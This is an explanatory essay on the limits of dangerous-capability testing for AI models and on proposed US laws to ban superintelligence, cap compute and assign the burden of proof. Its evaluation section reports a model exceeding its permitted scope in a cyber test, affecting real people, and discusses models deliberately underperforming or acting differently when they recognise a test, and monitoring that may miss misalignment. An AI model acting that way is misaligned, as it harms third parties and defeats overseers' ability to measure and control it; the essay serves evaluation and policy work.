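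*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

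Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 might therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

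This is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It also shows why high benchmark scores don't prove uplift in the laboratory. But with only nine completions, the trial could not distinguish a useless model from one that doubled a novice's chance of finishing, and a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried. By the time the researchers published in February 2026, developers had released better models, so the trial can't show how much today's models would help.

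### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

One success shows that a model can do something, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have been unlucky, had poor tools or run out of time.

Some of this uncertainty is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model tries to take over a network 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Statisticians look for the highest rate at which that would still happen 5% of the time:

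(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 9.5%

The true rate may well be zero, but at 95% confidence the test can't rule out anything up to 9.5%. At that rate, somebody with 20 independent attempts would have a good chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ ≈ 86%

Testers would need to see about 1,170 failures in a row to bring that 86% down to 5%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, this would total roughly $200,000, which a large developer could easily pay. A laboratory trial with 1,170 novices would be far more difficult.

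The 86% depends on the attempts being independent. If the model always fails because it is missing the same piece of knowledge, 20 attempts may be no better than one. But a human attacker can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. Attempts can also be very cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long range test with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI $1.19, so 20 attempts would cost about $24.

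By the same arithmetic, a tester needs far fewer runs to draw a useful conclusion from successes than from failures. After 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%, at the same level of confidence. That is enough to show that it usually succeeds there, whereas a worrying success rate would still have been quite possible after 30 failures.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

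Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required "ASL-3" safeguards for any model above its threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It applied the safeguards as a precaution.

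In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. The trial did not show that the model had crossed the threshold, because the groups were small and writing a plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon. But the difference in scores made it hard to conclude that the model was safely below the threshold.

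Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 with the precautionary safeguards in place. If the company was wrong about the danger, it had wasted some money and refused some legitimate questions from biologists. Keeping the model off the market would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

### When tests wear out

A benchmark stops being useful for ruling out dangerous abilities once models pass nearly everything in it, because a near-perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. Early in 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the top of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The model had succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limits.

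Anthropic's tests had the same problem. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests the company had used to show that earlier models could not automate its research. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Those researchers knew the work and had used the model, so their opinion has some value, but outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company's decision depends on a survey of its own staff.

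In June 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find a quick upper limit on its abilities, but could not find one. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and on mistakes it had seen, such as misreading subtle instructions. By November, abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

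The METR researcher who estimated the cost of the new tasks expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in a frontier model. Harder benchmarks would help for a while, but models may outgrow them before anyone finishes building them. A commenter on the essay suggests using problems that nobody has solved. These can't become too easy in the same way, though each one works only until somebody publishes the answer. Zero Energy is somewhat like this, because its builders did not know of a way in.

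### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't draw out its full abilities, a process called elicitation. This can include trying different instructions, providing better tools, allowing more time or training the model further on similar tasks. AISI says its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune the models for the evaluations. Underestimating matters more for these models, since anyone can download one and spend months improving it.

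A model's failure to show a dangerous capability is much less reassuring if testers made little effort to draw that capability out, though a success is just as convincing either way. Testers who report a failure should therefore say how hard they tried and how their effort compares with what a determined attacker could do.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or be more careful than in ordinary use. Researchers can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, make tests more realistic, and compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but none of these methods is certain to detect it.

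Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with internet access in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it depended on the models recognising the test.

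### METR's review of October 2026

These problems all arose in METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

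Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. It also claimed that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if the known problems turned out to be worse than expected. Anthropic listed the ways it might be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

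Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

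The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's argument but not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says the company did neither and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The reviewers accepted the rating mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to do great harm. That reason is the most likely to go out of date, since a more capable model would need a new assessment. In June, METR had also been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities through testing alone, so its confidence that the models were limited depended partly on trends and judgement. Its conclusion is reasonable for the models of July 2026 but offers little reassurance about later ones.

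### What a regulator should ask

When a company reports that its model is below a threshold, a regulator should first ask how many attempts the testers made and how high a success rate the results still allow. A report that the model never succeeded means little without the number of attempts. The company should also account for unfinished runs. AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra, for example, covers only finished runs. If a developer left out runs in which its model was doing badly or well, the success rate could be misleading.

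The regulator should then compare the test with the harm it is meant to predict. It could ask for a list of the important differences and whether each made the task easier or harder. For Zero Energy, the list would say that the missing defenders and the router error made the task easier and the limited budget made it harder. The regulator should also ask for results with safeguards on, which show what customers can do, and with safeguards off, which show what a thief or someone with a good jailbreak could do. Safeguards need continuing checks too. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

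The source of the evidence also matters. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can decide how much weight to give its conclusions. For its later study of AI research at Anthropic, METR also had the right to say whether the company had removed anything, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator could require both kinds of disclosure and also see the evidence that was left out.

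Finally, test results should expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For a model that failed a hacking test, the assumptions would include the tools it had and the amount of computation it could use. If the developer added tools or doubled the computation, it would have to run the test again.

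## Defining superintelligence in order to ban or control it

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Nobody can test for it the way they can test whether a model can take over a company's network, by building a network and letting the model try. Researchers have not agreed on which tasks count, and no existing system clearly qualifies. Some legislators and campaigners want to ban superintelligence, so they have to define it in advance. Misjudging the definition could also have worse consequences than misreading a law about paperwork, because a developer might have to close and its staff might go to prison.

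### A new name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and most other new documents. A week earlier he had complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The order made "superintelligence" harder to use because it was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*.

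The executive order takes its definition of "super intelligence" from an existing statute on AI. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. An email spam filter meets this definition. The order has made the already vague word "superintelligence" ambiguous too, because it can now mean either a hypothetical system more intelligent than any person or all the AI in use today.

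A company takes on no new duties when its product counts as "super intelligence" in this sense. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording and scope, and Dickey reads the order the same way in *AI by any other name?*. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The draft was therefore due by 28 November, but Congress would have to pass it before it changed any statute.

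On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. These commitments apply to "frontier models", whether or not they are superintelligent.

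The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They could be in place a month before the standards, so it isn't clear what they would check at first.

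The companies agreed these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that began 120 days of work in mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has commissioned a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws at its first official meeting.

### The proposals

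Campaigners for a ban mean something much narrower than the order does. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signatories. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill, quotes the statement's conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions would need defining too. If a fifth of experts still objected, for example, somebody would have to decide whether the rest amounted to a broad consensus.

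A month before the statement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could change itself in ways that might escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also counts.

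Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, but it would not ban superintelligence outright. The department would use what it learned to advise Congress on overseeing AI, including how to prevent or manage superintelligence. Because developers' duties would depend on training compute, a vague definition of superintelligence would do little harm and would mainly affect what the department studied.

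Much more depends on the definition in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it either can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

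The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

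### Defining it by the harm it could do

The disempowerment test is an outcome definition, because it identifies a system by the catastrophe that might follow. Campaigners often define systems this way when they call for a ban on AI that could cause human extinction. Hernandez (2025) criticises this approach from a lawyer's point of view in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work.) Her main objection is that a law defined by extinction can take effect only after the damage, when nobody is left to enforce it.

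A ban on AI that *has* caused extinction would certainly apply too late. A ban on AI that *could* cause it might apply earlier, just as officials can recall a car with faulty brakes before it crashes. But engineers know how brakes fail and can test them. To show that a model could disempower humanity, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a long series of unprecedented events was possible, while the company's experts said that it wasn't.

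Criminal penalties add to the difficulty because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court did this to part of a sentencing law about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected mainly to making judges assess an imagined, typical version of a crime, and it did not doubt laws that apply a risk standard to what somebody actually did. A court might therefore accept a ban on reckless AI development, but the disempowerment test looks closer to the kind of law the Supreme Court rejected.

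Hernandez also worries that companies would get round a loose definition, as multinationals legally avoid most of a tax. She says society can't accept a ban that is "80% avoided". She therefore wants strict liability, which holds a company responsible for crossing a line whatever its intent, with penalties too large to treat as a business expense. The Sanders–Casar penalties would be large enough, but strict liability also needs a line that a company can recognise before crossing it, and an outcome definition doesn't provide one.

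One person who replied to Hernandez's essay thought she was asking too much of a slogan. The United States once had a federal "assault weapons ban", and nobody expected that name to list the guns and features in the statute. Hernandez agreed that campaigns can be simpler than laws, but she objected to campaigners who couldn't be more specific when a legislator asked what they wanted to prohibit.

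### Comparing it with people

Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with people. Everybody roughly understands the idea, but turning it into a test means choosing the people, the tasks and the score. The table includes the campaign group ControlAI's licensing plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, and the 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors.

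| | Which people | Which tasks | How well | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better | Prohibition |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Humans | Most domains or tasks | Match or exceed, plus two other conditions | Study and advice to Congress |
| Sanders and Casar | Humans | A broad range | Match or exceed | Prohibition, destruction, prison |
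| ControlAI | Humans | "General tasks" | Surpass | Loss of licence, deletion, possible prosecution |
| Hendrycks and co-authors (for AGI) | A well-educated adult | Ten groups of mental abilities | Match or exceed | None |

Suppose a model takes 100 tests and beats the average adult on 90 of them, the average professional in the relevant field on 60, and the best person alive on 15. Such a mix of results is plausible. The model would fall far short of the October 2025 statement's description of superintelligence, but it may well be superintelligent under the Sanders–Casar wording, because 90 tests, and perhaps even 60, could be "a broad range". The choice of definition might determine whether a court orders the company to close.

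Politicians' and reporters' descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill differ on whether it would ban AI that only equals human ability. The official summary's wording, "match or exceed", would cover such AI. Two other descriptions would not: Cappelletti wrote that a system would have to exceed human ability, and a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

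The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the legislation in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does, the bill's "match or exceed" wording might prohibit a product that was already on sale. Some supporters would welcome that, but others who want to stop only a hypothetical future machine may not realise that the wording could cover existing ones.

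Hendrycks and his co-authors have done the most to replace the phrase "human intelligence" with a measurement. They start from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and divide mental ability into ten parts, each worth up to 10% of the total score. The parts include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and the ability to store long-term memories. A score of 100% means matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

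A model's total score can hide important differences. One model might get full marks in nine of ten areas and zero in memory, while another gets 90% in every area. Both would score 90% overall, but the paper compares the first to a brilliant colleague with amnesia. A regulator who set the threshold at 90% would treat the two models alike, and would ignore a model that was outstanding at hacking but scored 60% because it could not hear or remember.

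The paper's scale also doesn't measure superintelligence. A model far better at mathematics than any mathematician gets the same 10% for it as one that matches a well-educated adult, so the score can't show how far beyond people a model has gone. Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. Their scale measures progress towards AGI fairly well, as it was designed to, but it would need a second scale alongside it to support a ban on superintelligence.

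### Listing the warning signs

Hernandez prefers to ban precursors, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. She offers autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception only as illustrations. Researchers can test for such abilities without defining intelligence or waiting for a disaster.

Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures are less like bans than she implies. International inspectors use the first two to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect, and the missile figures come from export guidelines. Still, the figures are precise, and the first two rest on physics, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical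 mass. The plutonium figure is uncertain, though, because some physicists have argued that a skilled bomb-maker could manage with much less. As one reply to Hernandez noted, nobody knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AI.

The Sanders–Casar bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The first closely resembles the thresholds that companies already test for. But "deceive humans", taken literally, would cover Pluribus, a harmless 2019 program that bluffed professional poker players. A coding assistant that can edit its own settings arguably modifies its own functions. To be workable, the list would have to specify what the system deceives people about, how often and under what conditions, just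 as a useful threshold for hacking has to describe the network.

ControlAI would ban AI systems that "improve or develop other AI systems". The ban addresses a real worry that AI could speed up its own development until people lost control. But developers routinely use one model to write training material for another, so the rule as written would prohibit much ordinary work. A narrower version might apply only when no person approved the changes, but companies could then comply by having someone approve everything without reading it.

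A list can also leave out the ability that turns out to matter. In another reply, a commenter cites the assault weapons ban as a warning. Its drafters wanted fewer deaths, but the commenter thinks they mostly regulated guns that looked military and left powerful hunting rifles legal. An AI law could fail the same way if it named the abilities easiest to test in 2026. Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about the items on any list. In 2024 it dropped Hernandez's first example, replication without human help, as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

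Legislators could add to the list a general clause forbidding any other route to superintelligence. A commenter who works in Tokyo described Japan's tax authority as a model for enforcing such a clause. By his account, it deliberately leaves some lines unclear and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. It also publishes answers to companies' questions so that honest firms know roughly what to expect. Hernandez replied that a multinational could move its most dangerous work to a country with weaker rules. The general clause would make the law harder to evade, but it would bring back the uncertainty the list was meant to remove, and companies would have to trust officials to apply the clause fairly.

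### Limiting compute instead

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, believe that building a superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train AI, so the ban wouldn't depend on recognising superintelligence.

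| Amount | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed under monitoring |
| Computing power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Registered and kept in monitored facilities |

By the earlier estimates, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and training the model underlying DeepSeek's R1 took more than three times as much. A developer could train a model with 20 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens, but not a much larger one on the same data. People could keep using existing models, but no one could legally repeat the training that produced most of the well-known ones.

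The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. So someone with a small unregistered cluster could easily break the monitoring rule, but would find it hard to train a prohibited model in secret.

ControlAI uses higher figures and would license large projects instead of banning them all. A developer would need a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre would need one if it could do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. An unlicensed data centre running just below that speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March (2026) is cruder. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public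 from AI, but developers could still use existing computing power.

MIRI's researchers accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set their limits well below the largest existing models partly because of this uncertainty and partly because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the same argument in a book published that September. They proposed barring anyone from owning more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring, and admitted that they could not calculate how many chips would be fatal.

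A low limit gives people some time, but it would not work indefinitely by itself. If the compute needed for a skill fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Some improvements are also very cheap. According to one of the replies to Hernandez, about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. At $2 an hour per chip, that sum pays for roughly 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the level at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring.

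The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This brings back the definition problem that the compute limits were meant to avoid. Inspectors can count chips, but to classify a research paper they have to judge where its ideas might lead. A more efficient way to train models, for example, could help a hospital as well as a laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

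### A ban based on a guess

The main objection to MIRI's limits is that they would stop much useful work because of a danger nobody can measure. Millions of people have used models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without any catastrophe. Better models might help scientists find medicines or help defenders repair software, and people would certainly lose those benefits to avoid a harm that might never happen. The draft does let its proposed international agency make exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But many benefits of general-purpose models come from uses their developers did not plan, so nobody could apply for those exceptions in advance.

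MIRI's supporters reply that if one training run could produce a system that people can't control, a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act. One commenter replying to Hernandez recommends starting with a ban that is deliberately too broad and narrowing it as researchers learn more. The commenter adds that delay has its own risks, because companies that oppose any limit may become more powerful and society may come to depend on their products.

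The reply is strong if there is a substantial chance that one of the next few generations of models will be uncontrollable. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, told Cappelletti that catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Anyone who agrees with him should accept a ban even if it requires great sacrifices. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably refuse, even if they agree that extinction would be far worse than a delay to new medicines. Most of the argument is therefore about this probability, which no available test can settle.

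The plan to start with a broad ban and narrow it later also depends on new evidence. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could study existing models and train small ones, and they might learn a good deal about how to control AI. But they could not build a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP to test whether it is safe, so anyone who wanted to raise the limit would have to rely on evidence from much smaller systems.

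## Deciding who must prove what before a model is stopped

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit large training runs until somebody could show that they were safe. By contrast, a company can sell most consumer products, such as kettles, without approval, and a regulator who wants one withdrawn has to show that it is dangerous. Medicines are closer to MIRI's approach, since a drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a new one. Four proposals for a federal AI law circulated in the second half of 2026, and they differ mainly over whether developers must show that a frontier model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous.

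Whoever has the burden of proof loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how sure the decision-maker must be. In most American civil cases, a judge or jury only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not.

### A model nobody is sure about

Suppose a large company wants to release Model C next month. In a trial, 60 novices use the model and 60 use only the internet, and both groups attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for making a dangerous virus. Twelve people with the model finish, compared with five without it. Model C seems to make success 2.4 times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 6.4, so it might make no difference. After considering the trial, the safeguards and everything else they know, the evaluators put the chance that Model C is dangerous at 40%. "Dangerous" here means that releasing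 it would create a catastrophic risk under the formula of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Model C has a 40% chance of being dangerous, so it would be allowed whether the government had to show that it is more likely dangerous than not or the developer had to show that it is more likely safe than not. But it would be stopped if the developer had to make the regulator 95% sure that it is safe, because the evidence supports only 60%. A law that puts the burden of proof on developers without saying how sure the regulator must be therefore leaves open whether a model like this would be stopped.

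### The four proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after publishing the much longer draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and in the same week Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Politico published the fourth proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, on 16 October.

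The table draws on the July text of FRONTIER and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three congressional bills. The last row is a prediction.

| | FRONTIER (July) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops a model | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Lack of approval | Failing government standards, or a decision that it is too dangerous | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk |
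| Who evaluates it | Private organisations with a government licence | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the company | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |
| Model C | Probably released, perhaps after a pause | Held until approved | Depends on the standards | Almost certainly released |

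Trahan's revision keeps the private verification organisations and the government's power to block a model. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills in Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### FRONTIER: the government has to justify the order

Under the July version, a developer can release a model without permission, and the Secretary of Commerce can then suspend or restrict it. The Secretary can also restrict a model's development or the developer's internal use of it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent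 catastrophic risk. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

The Secretary could probably justify a provisional order against Model C. Commerce would then have 45 days to find better evidence, which isn't long for laboratory biology. A new trial with four times as many people and the same success rates would narrow the interval to between 1.5 and 3.9, which would show that the model helps. But that trial would need 480 novices, about three times as many as the largest public trial of this kind. If the evidence were still unclear when the order expired, the developer could start selling Model C.

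A developer can challenge an order at a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify it, and then in the federal courts in Washington. Each order must state its basis and what the developer has to do to get it lifted, and Congress receives a copy. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026. The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence users. A future Secretary could argue that a similar letter rested on different grounds and was therefore not covered.

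"Imminent" is less strict in this bill than it sounds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the harms in the formula. Read literally, this covers a *risk* that is present now, even if the disaster isn't close. Model B, which has a 1-in-200 yearly chance of causing a massacre, could therefore qualify. A judge might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning of "about to happen", and the order would then fail. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence that says which meaning they intend.

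The bill also has a more demanding test, but failing it doesn't by itself stop a model. The largest developers must hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. The organisation might well decide that Model C fails this test. But it only has to refer the case to the Secretary, within 72 hours, if it determines that a catastrophic risk is imminent. A model could therefore fail the test and stay on sale while the developer works on the recommended improvements.

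Two smaller choices of wording could also decide Model C's case. FRONTIER adds "cyber weapon" to the kinds of weapon listed in the state laws, which closes much of the gap those laws leave for criminals who closely direct a model. But the help must be "not publicly available". If a rival's chatbot already gives novices the same help, Model C's developer could argue that the help is public and doesn't count. A separate exclusion, for information, allows comparison only with sources other than foundation models. Rival chatbots thus seem to be irrelevant under the bill when the danger lies in information but may matter when it lies in assistance, though the two are hard to tell apart.

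Other proposals would give similar powers to different people. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Homeland Security knows more about attacks on infrastructure, while Commerce already has CAISI's testers and is also responsible for promoting American business. The two departments could reasonably reach different decisions after reading the same report on Model C.

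### Anthropic's draft: a judge has to agree

Anthropic's draft uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, including "foreseeable", but its bar for stopping a model, "imminent", is much higher. A harm is foreseeable if a sensible person could anticipate it, even if it is years away, while "imminent" concerns how soon it might come. Somebody using Model C to make a virus is foreseeable, since the trial was designed around that possibility, but no one can point to a person who is about to try.

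The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's conclusions. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. American judges usually accept an agency's technical findings if there is reasonable evidence for them. Here, a judge with no scientific training would have to decide afresh what an interval from 0.9 to 6.4 means, after hearing from two sets of experts. With a 40% chance of danger and no known attacker, Commerce would very probably lose.

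The court would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale. This may matter less than he suggests, because a judge who has just found an imminent catastrophic risk is unlikely to forget about it. But a company's lawyers could quote the wording in their favor, and the other side would have no equivalent wording to quote.

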